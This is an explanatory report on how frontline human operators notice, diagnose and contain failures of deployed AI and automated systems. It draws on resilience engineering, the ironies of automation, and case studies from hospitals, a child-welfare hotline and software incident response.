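# The role of frontline operators in catching and containing failures of deployed AI systems

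## What does a frontline operator do when an AI system fails?

A frontline operator is a person who works directly with a running AI system, or with its output, and can act on what it does. Examples include nurses who read computed risk scores, programmers who review an AI agent's code, and staff who respond to help requests from driverless cars. When such a system fails, the operator is often the only person who can limit the damage. Operators catch a failure when they notice that an output or action is wrong before it causes its full harm. They contain a failure by stopping, correcting or working around the system to limit harm that has already begun.

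Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe a hypothetical nurse working the night shift in the surgical wing of an understaffed hospital. Alarms have gone off all night, most of them for nothing. An AI dashboard rates every patient's vital signs second by second to help the nurse tell which alarms matter. It marks one patient as low risk, and the nurse moves on. Minutes later an alarm goes off because that patient's oxygen has plunged. The nurse rushes back and stabilises the patient, and only afterwards sees that the patient's heart rate had been climbing for several hours and that the algorithm had missed it.

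The story is made up, but real models have the same weakness. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict hospital deaths respond when a patient gets worse. Some models trained only on existing patient data missed about 66% of the injuries that could lead to death, according to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025).

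The nurse's work that night had four steps: notice that something was wrong, diagnose the problem, intervene, and recover, which meant bringing the patient and the rest of the ward back to a normal state. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University and one of the story's three authors, had listed much the same abilities in 2016 for teams that run large internet services. He wrote in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that these teams have to quickly recognise anomalies, coordinate, stop trouble from spreading, choose which functions to save and prepare to recover.

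An operator can contain a failure without having caught it. The nurse intervened well but noticed late, and returned to the bedside because of an ordinary oxygen alarm, not because of any doubt about the dashboard. There were also two problems to diagnose. The patient's condition needed immediate attention, so the fault in the dashboard came to light only after the emergency. Until someone works out what that fault is, every other patient's low-risk mark is in some doubt, and recovery should include checking those patients again.

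Diagnosis also takes time that operators need for the other steps. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The cues flight crews received could be too ambiguous to show which automated system was misbehaving, and one system could hide the misbehaviour of another. The misbehaviour could also speed up events, leaving crews less time to understand it.

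### Three positions

What an operator can do at each step depends on the operator's role. The AI system may only advise, giving a score or recommendation to a person who then decides, as on the nurse's ward. It may act by itself while the operator watches, ready to override it by rejecting or replacing its output. Or it may run with nobody watching until it gets stuck and calls for help, as in remote assistance for driverless cars, where people at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance without steering it.

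*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such roles by how the person causally affects the output. A person is a "gate" if the process stops without their contribution, and a "switch" if the output takes effect unless they prevent or change it. A supervisor is a switch, while a remote assistant is a gate for the one step on which the vehicle is waiting. The same person can be both, as in the paper's example of a car that needs confirmation for each lane change but chooses its own route unless someone objects. That car's emergency braking happens too fast for any human to correct.

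When an AI system marks a patient as low-risk, the patient moves down the nurse's list of things to look at. The mark doesn't require the nurse to make a decision, so by default nothing happens. No treatment starts without a clinician, but that rule doesn't ensure that anyone reviews a low-risk mark. A system that prioritizes what people look at can leave them with the formal power to decide but nothing that prompts them to use it.

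The positions overlap even more with AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person using an agent must at the same time approve its actions, check their accuracy and foresee their side effects.

### Wrong while running normally

The dashboard in the story kept updating every second and showing a rating in the usual place during the failure. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a model that scores credit applications for a lender moving into a new group of customers. Every application is scored on time and every availability gauge stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Engineers of distributed computer systems have long known of "grey failure", in which a component neither fully works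 nor fully fails, and Shelby argues that AI makes this the normal case.

An outage alarm cannot detect a failure in which the AI system keeps running but its outputs are wrong. Detecting that requires monitoring whether the inputs have changed and whether the outputs still match reality. Some organisations will have this monitoring, but it tends to work on batches of past cases, so on a hospital ward at night the nurse may be the only check on the system's rating of a particular patient.

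Operators also can't rely on the model to flag its own mistake. Woods cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are actually in. Such a machine does the right thing for the situation it represents, and the harm comes from the difference between that situation and the real one. A narrow task can make this worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a particular task, leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise have reported.

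Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in older automation, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it. The readings stay steady while the controller makes larger and larger corrections, and operators see the trend only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A risk score that is usually right does not fail obviously when it is wrong, because its format stays the same.

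### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering studies what people draw on when a system fails in a way they had not planned for, which matters if nobody can list all the ways it will fail. David Woods helped to found the field in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he distinguishes resilience from reliability, which is a record of past performance, and from robustness, which is the ability to withstand threats that somebody has already understood. He defines resilience as the ability to stretch to handle an event that falls outside both the normal plan and the contingency plans.

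Stretching is possible when workers have adaptive capacity, meaning the spare time, skill, people and freedom of action to change how they work when a plan no longer fits the situation. On the ward, this could be ten unscheduled minutes, a colleague able to take over two patients, or permission to ignore the dashboard. Woods (2018) stresses that the ability to change a plan must exist before it is needed. For example, a hospital cannot hire a second nurse in the minutes after an oxygen alarm.

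Three more terms describe how that capacity holds up or runs out. Brittleness is a sudden collapse in performance when events exceed what a system was built to handle. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to extend performance when surprises push a system past its limits. Saturation occurs when current demands use up all capacity to respond, so the next event goes unhandled.

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility starts from the facts that resources are finite and that things change. Every unit, whether a person, a team or a department, can therefore handle only a limited range of events, and eventually some event will fall outside that range. No unit can keep enough in reserve for everything, so each needs neighbours who can see when it is close to its limit and will help, as an emergency room with mass casualties needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital. Woods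 proposes measuring the risk of saturation, which compares a unit's remaining capacity with the demands of present and coming events. Two nurses may both seem to be coping, but if one has a quiet ward and the other has two patients in trouble, the next alarm is more likely to overwhelm the second.

The evidence for the theory is mostly case studies from hospitals, military history and internet operations, in which people either stretched their capacity successfully or ran out of it. These cases are useful for understanding how things go wrong, but they do not establish how often a typical ward or control room comes near saturation. The theory also does not specify how much spare capacity is enough.

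Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns of breakdown, and each could occur on the nurse's ward.

**Exhausting the capacity to respond.** Woods and Branlat use the term decompensation for trouble that grows and cascades until a unit has no responses left. Physicians use the same word for a patient whose body has been making up for an illness and no longer can. The invented patient, whose heart rate rose for hours before their oxygen suddenly fell, is close to a textbook case. A ward can decompensate too. A nurse makes up for missing colleagues by shortening each check and relying on the dashboard, and for most of the night this works well enough that nobody outside the ward sees a problem. Then a second patient collapses while the nurse is at the bedside of the first. Woods thinks anticipation offsets this risk, which here would mean asking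 for help while the ward still has some spare capacity.

Hospital units can work at cross-purposes, each acting sensibly but together making things worse. Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied how emergency departments deal with other hospital units in *Colliding Dilemmas*. In one hospital, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until laboratory tests or treatments were complete, possibly because a rule required it to keep one nurse per patient. This protected intensive care but left the sickest patients waiting in a department with less room to look after them. Some units also held on to beds they did not yet need. Suppose the surgical nurse stabilises the patient and asks for a transfer, but intensive care delays or refuses it in the same way. The ward then keeps its most demanding patient on its most stretched night, and the nurse has less time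 for the other patients, including any the dashboard has also rated wrongly.

**Holding to an outdated model.** People and organisations keep using an approach that used to work while evidence builds up that the situation has changed. The nurse does this if the low-risk mark still shapes the round after the patient's heart rate has begun to climb. The hospital might do it if it came to trust the dashboard's ratings in the first good months and still trusts them after the wing starts admitting different kinds of patients. Woods's own example is the Columbia accident. Under pressure to meet its production goals, NASA had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. In Increment's interview, Woods says that people who adapt well act on early, weak signs, and that those who wait for definite proof face a much bigger problem.

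### The ironies of automation

Resilience engineering explains what operators need, and Bainbridge had explained twenty years earlier why automation tends to take it away. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the hard parts that the designer could not think how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support.

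Two of the tasks left to operators are to watch the machine and to take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because it was given the job for deciding faster and weighing more factors than a person can. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

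Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level in a few smooth actions, but after a long time spent only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, correct, and set the process swinging, as an inexperienced one would. Knowledge of the plant also fades, as does the operator's sense of what the process is currently doing. That sense takes time to build, and manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and more work.

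Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and the automated systems relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Bainbridge thought it was perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. Some operators seem to have felt the loss of skill themselves. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

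Not all of this fits the nurse. The vigilance studies concern screens on which almost nothing happens, whereas the nurse has too many alarms. The nurse also treats patients all night, so most clinical skills stay in use. The dashboard takes over only the work of reading several hours of a chart and judging who is getting worse. Still, Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at for their own work and may miss it in others, so a nurse who no longer needs to read heart-rate trends could well stop noticing them. I expect the argument to apply most to supervisors of systems that nearly always work, because automation has taken over their whole task. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, which implies that the problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable.

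A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Dependence and erosion

One claim from this work is that AI deployments depend on their operators' ability to adapt. In a conference lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods said that systems in general are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than that would suggest because workers fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise argues that safety engineering treats variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. If this holds for AI, the people around a system deserve part of the credit for its good record, and managers who give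 the AI all the credit may cut the staff and time that helped produce that record. The claim would be much weaker if operators caught very few failures, or if their corrections did as much harm as good.

The other claim is that AI deployments erode the capacity they depend on. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Loss of skill is discussed most, but operators can also lose staffing, time and authority. In another of the scenarios invented by Morey and colleagues, a nuclear control room runs with far fewer people after an AI warning system arrives. To show erosion, a study has to compare operators before and after long use of AI, or operators with and without such use. An experiment by Morey and colleagues found that a misleading prediction can immediately worsen a nurse's judgement, so poor performance with AI doesn't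 by itself show that skill has faded.

Either claim could be true without the other. A system might depend heavily on operators who keep their skills, and operators might lose a skill they no longer need to run the system without making it much less safe.

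## How did workers keep unreliable systems running before AI?

The claim that workers compensate for the weaknesses of brittle systems comes largely from field studies of hospitals and internet companies, which dealt with older technology than today's AI. The researchers watched people at work or reconstructed a single difficult event from interviews and computer records.

### Finding a bed in a full hospital

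Richard Cook, a physician who studied safety at the University of Chicago, wrote about intensive care units that were always full. His 2006 study, *Being Bumpable*, follows one patient who needed an intensive care bed after surgery. The operation finished before a bed was free, so the patient spent a few hours in a recovery room until one came up (MacKinnon, Barnaby and colleagues, *Adding Resilience to Hospital Bed Allocation, using FRAM*, 2023). Cook pointed out that this version of events leaves out most of the work, which consisted of phone calls, disputes, extra tasks and changes of plan.

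In a full unit, a new patient gets a bed only when someone else leaves. Staff keep track of which patients are "bumpable", meaning well enough to move out if someone sicker needs the bed. They weigh this against the chance of a "bounceback", a patient who leaves too early and has to return. Woods and Hollnagel, two founders of resilience engineering, built their analysis around the word "bumpable" because it describes what the staff adapt around. Knowing who can move saves time when surgery calls, but the patient who moves out takes on some of the risk.

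MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same problem at a large English children's hospital today. Managers, nurses and doctors meet at about half past eight each morning to match the day's planned operations against the beds they expect to have. That assessment is probably out of date by ten. If an emergency then arrives and the unit is full, staff could pause planned operations, but the nurses are reluctant to do that and prefer to set up a temporary bed. The nurse who leads the team stops coordinating and looks after the extra patient, who moves into the main unit when space opens up. The hospital has no overall protocol for any of this, and some staff described it as "the parts all falling into place when it needs to".

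Emergency departments have even less control over who arrives. In 2008, the emergency physician Robert Wears and colleagues described how these departments adapt as patient loads rise. In *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison observed resident physicians dealing with several acute patients arriving at once and found that they regularly improvised as part of ordinary care. For *Emergency Department Crowding*, Morrison and Wears built a simulation of patients moving through a department. The simulated department coped better when it had looser limits on beds or staff who were more capable of handling the load. The model is deliberately simple, so a hospital cannot use it to calculate how many extra beds would have the same effect as more capable staff.

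### The frozen drug cabinet

The most detailed of the hospital studies, Wears and Cook's *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, reconstructs one failure of a hospital's computer-controlled drug cabinets from interviews with emergency staff, pharmacists, computer specialists and the manufacturer's representative. The hospital kept almost all its drugs in 40 of these cabinets. One day a patient in the emergency department developed severe respiratory distress, and about three minutes later the doctors ordered emergency drugs. The nurse who went to get them found an unresponsive keyboard and the message "Printer not available".

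The nurse soon gave up on the cabinet. By about the eighth minute, a clerk was alerting the pharmacy while other nurses tried nearby cabinets and searched places where drugs were likely to have been left. At twelve minutes, the doctors realised that the drugs would be late. They opened the crash cart, a wheeled chest of supplies for cardiac arrest, and prepared to put in a breathing tube if the patient got worse.

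A pharmacist arrived a minute later. The cabinet had a bypass for this situation, but its drawers had no drug names on them, and only the frozen computer could show what they held. The pharmacist did not use the bypass and instead arranged for runners to carry drugs up from the pharmacy one floor below. Before the runners were in place, someone found albuterol, which opens the airways, in another treatment area. The patient had received everything by the thirtieth minute, 15 minutes before the cabinet worked again, and began to improve. The patient still needed a breathing tube some hours later, but went home after eight days with no lasting harm. The participants estimated many of these times afterwards.

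The failure began while another group of workers, the pharmacy staff, was containing a different one. The ward cabinets released a drug only if they found an approved order for it in the hospital's main information system. When that system crashed during an upgrade, pharmacy staff switched off the check so that ward nurses could still get drugs. They switched it back on when the system recovered, then had to switch it off again when the system crashed a second time. Each switch required the computers to exchange messages about every item in every cabinet, and the last time, the messages flooded the cabinets. The pharmacy staff had assumed that the emergency department was safe because its cabinets had never used the check. Nobody found out what set off the flood, or why the emergency cabinet did not recover with most of the others.

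### Engineers and their outages

Software engineers face similar surprises more often, and their tools record much of what they do. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017) reports on a two-day workshop held in New York during that storm. The SNAFUcatchers were a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and a research laboratory at Ohio State University. Each company's engineers presented an incident they had chosen, and engineers from the other companies questioned them about it. The Ohio State researchers had already spent weeks on site watching these teams work.

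One incident began during the setup of a single test server. The installed version of Apache, the program that serves web pages, clashed with a new application, so someone changed the setup instructions to force the newest version. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes then began installing that version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start. The engineers noticed quickly, but more servers dropped out while they worked, and some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache. They had to consider how many servers they could lose before they had a diagnosis. Restarting Apache worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. The site stayed up in the meantime because automatic updates were broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

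At another company, the service that built and tested code for hundreds of teams became unresponsive. The engineers deleted stale machines, restarted the service and raised its limits, but the trouble kept coming back. They began to suspect a message queue hosted by an outside provider. The provider's console showed the queue as healthy, and the provider assured them it was. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered. They normally made such changes through the service that had just failed, but they had already set up another way to make them.

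In the third incident, an audit program that recorded engineers' commands made every command hang because it was trying to write to a jammed log. Each command the engineers typed to find the fault slowed the machine further. They didn't consider the real source, a downstream program, until late in the response.

All three teams were surprised by how their own systems worked. Nobody fully understood the system, and the engineers' skill lay in revising a partial understanding quickly. They relied on simple typed commands and raw logs because their monitoring displays mostly covered problems people had already anticipated. One or two people started on each problem and others soon joined, some without being asked. Co-workers who weren't needed stayed away from the responders' desks, and some stayed free in case something else broke.

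Bringing in extra people also takes time. Someone has to tell a newcomer what has happened and what the team has tried, and that person is usually busy with the fault. When an expert joins late, the easy fixes have already failed, and earlier attempts may have changed the problem. The SNAFUcatchers note that some experts therefore keep up with the running system between incidents, which limits how much other work they can do.

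### How often automation needs rescuing

Three incidents cannot show how common this is. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) covers a larger sample, and people had to intervene in 75% of the 189 incidents it analysed. The incidents came from the VOID, a public database founded by Courtney Nash that holds about 10,000 software incident reports from just under 600 companies. Nash searched the reports for terms related to automation, such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "alert", and kept 189 of the 459 results. Nash then labelled what automation did in each incident, for example whether it detected the trouble, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution.

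Automation often played more than one of these roles in the same incident. The VOID's announcement of the results (2024) lists ways automation made incidents worse. In a retry storm, for example, programs keep repeating failed requests and overload a system that is already struggling. Automation also sometimes blocked access to the logs that engineers needed.

The 75% figure supports only the claim that, once a failure involving automation is serious enough for a public report, people usually have to help end it. Companies mostly publish reports about incidents that customers noticed, so a fault that automation repaired in two seconds is unlikely to be in the database. The search terms also bring in incidents where automation may have done little more than sound an alarm. The figure comes from before AI agents could do much of the searching and repair themselves, so it is not a current rate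 for AI.

### What the workers drew on

All of these cases involved slack, though often nobody had planned it. The hospital had people who could run up a flight of stairs and drugs waiting to go back into stock. The web company had servers that had failed to update. Planned slack, such as the team leader at the children's hospital or the software team's second route for making changes, is more dependable but more visible in a budget.

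Workers also knew how the work was really done. The nurses knew where stray drugs tended to be. The cabinets' planners had assumed the crash cart would cover any breakdown, because they had not thought of a patient who needed drugs within minutes but whose heart had not yet stopped. Nurses and emergency doctors had raised safety objections, but they were not on the planning team, and the organisation treated them as obstructive.

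Workers needed colleagues because much of the work had to happen at the same time, and one nurse could not have called the pharmacy, tried the other cabinets, searched the treatment areas and prepared for intubation all at once. Staff also needed freedom to depart from procedure. The pharmacist could reject the official bypass and send runners, and the engineers could abandon a queue that its provider called healthy.

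Each of these resources is of limited use on its own. The pharmacy staff were free to switch off the order check, but they did not know that this could freeze cabinets in the emergency department. An outside expert has knowledge but may slow the team down for a while because they need so much explained to them.

### The law of fluency

Woods's law of fluency states that people who have adapted well to difficult work do it so smoothly that others cannot see how difficult it is. Woods and Hollnagel add that adaptations often become a standard part of a job and then no longer look like adaptations. This affects even trained observers. *Expressions of Resilience in the Emergency Department*, based on observation at a large inner-city teaching hospital, calls it "somewhat striking" that overcrowding had not led to more failures.

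Suppose a manager at the children's hospital reviews staffing records and sees that the senior nurse leading the team has no patients of their own on most days, and that the unit almost always finds a bed. The manager gives the team leader a full set of patients and saves a salary. For weeks this makes no difference, because no emergency arrives while the unit is full. When one does, nobody is free to care for a patient in the temporary bed, and whoever reviews the incident will probably blame the unusual number of patients that day.

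According to Wears and Cook, parts of the hospital similarly took the cabinet failure as evidence that the system was safe, since the staff had overcome the problem and nobody had been harmed. The hospital was in a severe financial crisis and wanted the savings that tighter stock control promised, so it kept moving drugs and supplies into similar cabinets, often with little warning. Yet the first drug to reach the patient had come from another treatment area, and tight stock control tends to remove drugs that are within easy reach. The nurses drew the opposite conclusion and began hoarding drugs. Wears and Cook report repeated conflict over the cabinets but no later harm to patients, so the case is better evidence of the managers' reasoning than of its consequences.

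Many software teams include a "where we got lucky" heading in their incident reviews. In Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash argues that they should record what people did well instead, because what looks like luck is often somebody's expertise. This would at least give managers a record of the work before they decide whether to pay for it. The change could go too far, though, because the broken updates that kept the web company's site running were luck.

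No failure count can be evidence against the law if frequent failures are read as a sign that a ward is overloaded and rare failures as a sign that skilled staff are hiding the overload. Some wards also have few failures because the work is manageable. To distinguish these wards from overloaded ones, researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without the resource in question, or track what happens on days when the spare nurse is away. None of these field studies did that.

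### How far to trust the cases

The researchers chose most of these events because something had gone wrong and people had coped. The STELLA companies picked their own incidents, all of which the engineers had handled successfully. These cases cannot show how often workers fail to contain a problem, or how often a fault would have gone away by itself. The same few people, Cook, Wears, Woods and Hollnagel, also studied the cases, developed the theory and wrote much of it up together.

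Researchers who use these cases defend them partly on methodological grounds. Woods and Hollnagel favour cases near saturation because at other times routine hides how people adapt. The SNAFUcatchers argue that experts are better at solving problems than at explaining how they solved them, so researchers need to trace what the experts typed and said during a real event. These are good reasons to use cases to learn how people respond.

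*Minding the Gaps* (2008) describes resilience as a property that is not tied to counts of adverse events or estimates of their probability. Nemeth, Wears and colleagues are right that a low count can hide a ward with no spare capacity. But a hospital choosing between another nurse and better software needs some estimate of what each would prevent, and the case studies do not provide one.

Workarounds can also do harm, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on operators for safety. Both the cabinet flood and the Apache outage started with a sensible local fix whose effects spread further than anyone expected. Hoarding drugs helps one nurse but makes the stock records wrong for everyone else. A temporary bed takes staff away from the main unit. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis on 348 reports from the VOID, found that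 more than half of the incidents came from changes to software, so in many cases people are repairing the effects of a recent change made by people or their tools.

Improvised fixes also vary in quality. For *Strategies for adapting under pressure*, Page, Irving and colleagues interviewed 20 senior staff from intensive care units in four British hospitals. They started from the observation that adaptations in health care are usually improvised, vary widely and are not coordinated between teams. They wanted to help hospitals prepare such strategies in advance, which would preserve flexibility while helping other departments know what to expect.

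Wears and Cook, like the SNAFUcatchers, argue that no single action caused these failures. The weaknesses already existed, and the triggers were often minor. Forbidding workarounds would also have left ward nurses with no way to get most drugs while the information system was down. That is a fair defence of the pharmacy staff, but people who change a running system still need some way to see what else the change will affect.

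### What carries over to AI

The findings about resources should carry over best to AI systems, because they depend little on the kind of machine. An operator working around a faulty AI system will still need time, someone to call and another way to get the job done. Hidden connections between systems should matter at least as much, since an AI system that takes in data from many sources can go wrong when any of them changes. The law of fluency should also apply wherever staff correct an AI system's output and nobody records the corrections.

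The studies contain much less about how workers notice a failure. The nurse at the cabinet could tell within moments that it was not working, and intensive care staff knew that their beds were full. The engineers had alarms, slow machines and complaints from users. A risk score that is wrong but looks normal gives its user none of these signals. The closest match is the message queue that appeared healthy on its console. The engineers became suspicious of it only because the service that relied on it had visibly stopped working.

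AI failures may also be harder to repair. The STELLA engineers had built much of what they were fixing and could trace one event to the next in the logs. A nurse or call handler who uses an AI product usually has no access to such logs, and even its developers may not know why a model produced a particular output. The nurse or call handler can often contain the failure in the case at hand by ignoring the output and doing the task another way, but the fault remains for the next user until someone with access to the model hears about it.

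## How do operators catch and repair AI failures in real deployments?

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once worked with a risk score that was sometimes wrong, and nothing alerted them to the errors. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", which sends a social worker to visit the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. The county hoped the tool would help most when a call was too vague for screeners to decide.

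One model behind the score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The screener sees the highest result for any child in the case. If any child's removal score reaches 18, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject the case.

After the launch, the live database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, and this went unnoticed for some time. A family with a long record could therefore appear to have a short one. Most of the scores shown on screen were still correct or close to it, but some errors put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold.

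De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners followed wrong scores. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. If screeners simply followed the tool, two families with the same score on screen would have the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores were. The analysis covered 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

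When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They also resisted some mistaken mandatory labels, sending 66% of all labelled cases for investigation but 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and the paper found no clear pattern for these errors except at the top of the scale.

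Later decisions by social workers support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

If screeners had ignored the tool, the pattern would have looked much the same, but their behaviour did change after the launch. They still screened in about 45% of calls, but the calls they chose matched the correct scores more closely than before. For cases that should have been mandatory, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners sent such cases for investigation about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it wasn't. This suggests that the displayed score doesn't explain the whole increase, though there may have been too few badly wrong scores for a difference to show. Perhaps the tool's arrival also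 made screeners look harder at the records.

The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the missing history. They had time to look, and they had learned to read those records before any score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but because they studied past decisions, they could not vary the conditions to see which mattered most. They also ask whether staff who start after the launch would do as well.

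A screener who relied on the call and the records could depart from a bad score without recognising that it was bad, and this seems to be what happened. The paper suggests that screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they did not discover it. It adds that a list of inputs might instead have discouraged them from opening the full records. Screeners limited the damage to individual families, but the queries kept producing bad scores for later calls.

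The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate from correct inputs. The study therefore shows how screeners handled bad data, but not how they handled scores that were wrong about a family despite correct inputs.

### Nurses between an algorithm and the doctors

Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital, was wrong so often that the hospital planned for its errors. The system went live in the emergency department in November 2018 and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can shut down organs. A deep-learning model updates the risk scores every hour. Nurses on the rapid response team follow the scores on an iPad and phone the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. The physician decides whether to treat.

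*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Sepsis Watch model had a positive predictive value of 20% at the high-risk threshold, so about four in five high-risk flags were false alarms. An earlier system at the hospital sent alerts straight to busy staff. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. To prevent a repeat, the Sepsis Watch team put a nurse between the model and the staff.

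The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project at Duke through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) uses the term "repair work" for the effort of fitting a new tool into the relationships and routines it disrupts. Rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke.

The nurses' calls to physicians were difficult because the nurses did not see the patients themselves, as Royer (2020) notes in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, and the model gave no reasons for its flags. If a physician asked why a patient was at risk, the nurses had no good answer, so they began reading the patient's chart before they phoned. Sendak and colleagues, who built the tool, had not included this step in their design. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nursing team, told WIRED (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*) that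 the nurses gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call".

Nurses also had to persuade doctors who were not used to taking direction from them and often did not know them. One nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?" when told of the plan (Hao, 2020, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Nurses learned which times of day to avoid and how to gauge whether a doctor was willing to hear about an algorithm. Hao reports that they settled on one call a day about several high-risk patients, when the physicians were least busy.

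Waiting for a quiet moment to raise a flag probably made doctors more willing to listen, but it may also have delayed treatment. In Duke's own data, sepsis developed an average of about two hours after admission, and the treatment guidelines require dozens of steps within six hours of detection. A delayed flag is less useful as an early warning. Hao does not report how long flags were delayed.

The nurses could not learn how the model worked from reading the chart, and some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the records for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Such wrong theories can hide errors. For example, a nurse who believes in the keyword search might dismiss a correct flag after finding a harmless mention of infection in the chart. Duke changed its training and documentation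 after hearing about such misunderstandings.

The Duke research describes the nurses' work in detail but does not count how many false alarms they recognised or how many true ones they persuaded a sceptical doctor to take seriously. Hospital managers told the researchers that care had improved dramatically. Elish and Watkins wondered how much of the improvement came from the app and how much from the nurses' phone calls, which kept physicians thinking about sepsis. If much of it came from the calls, a hospital that bought the software without having nurses make them would benefit much less.

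### Correcting AI-written visit notes

Clinicians who use an ambient scribe check the AI's work many times a day. The scribe listens to a visit and drafts the medical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Some of its errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports from a Dutch-language clinic where a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which appeared after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That mistake is more dangerous because it looks like ordinary medical advice, and a reader who had not been at the visit would have little reason to doubt it.

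*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI drafts and signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 33 specialties and two commercial AI scribes. A program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edited passages and sorted by content.

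Most of the edits changed medical content. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, with some passages counted in more than one group. Changes to tone or how certain a statement sounded were much rarer. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams.

These figures do not directly measure errors. A clinician who changes "cramping" to "cramping at night" may be adding a detail that the draft left out or one that nobody said aloud. The coders also agreed only moderately on how to classify the edits.

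A more serious limit is that Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. Their study shows what clinicians change, but not how many errors remain in the notes they sign. Measuring that would require comparing signed notes, including unedited ones, with what was said and done in the visit.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a comparison in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This improvement may not carry over to ambient scribes. Speech recognition turns speech into text, whereas a scribe also chooses what to include, so it can leave out something important and still produce a note that reads well. According to the paper, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise that something is absent.

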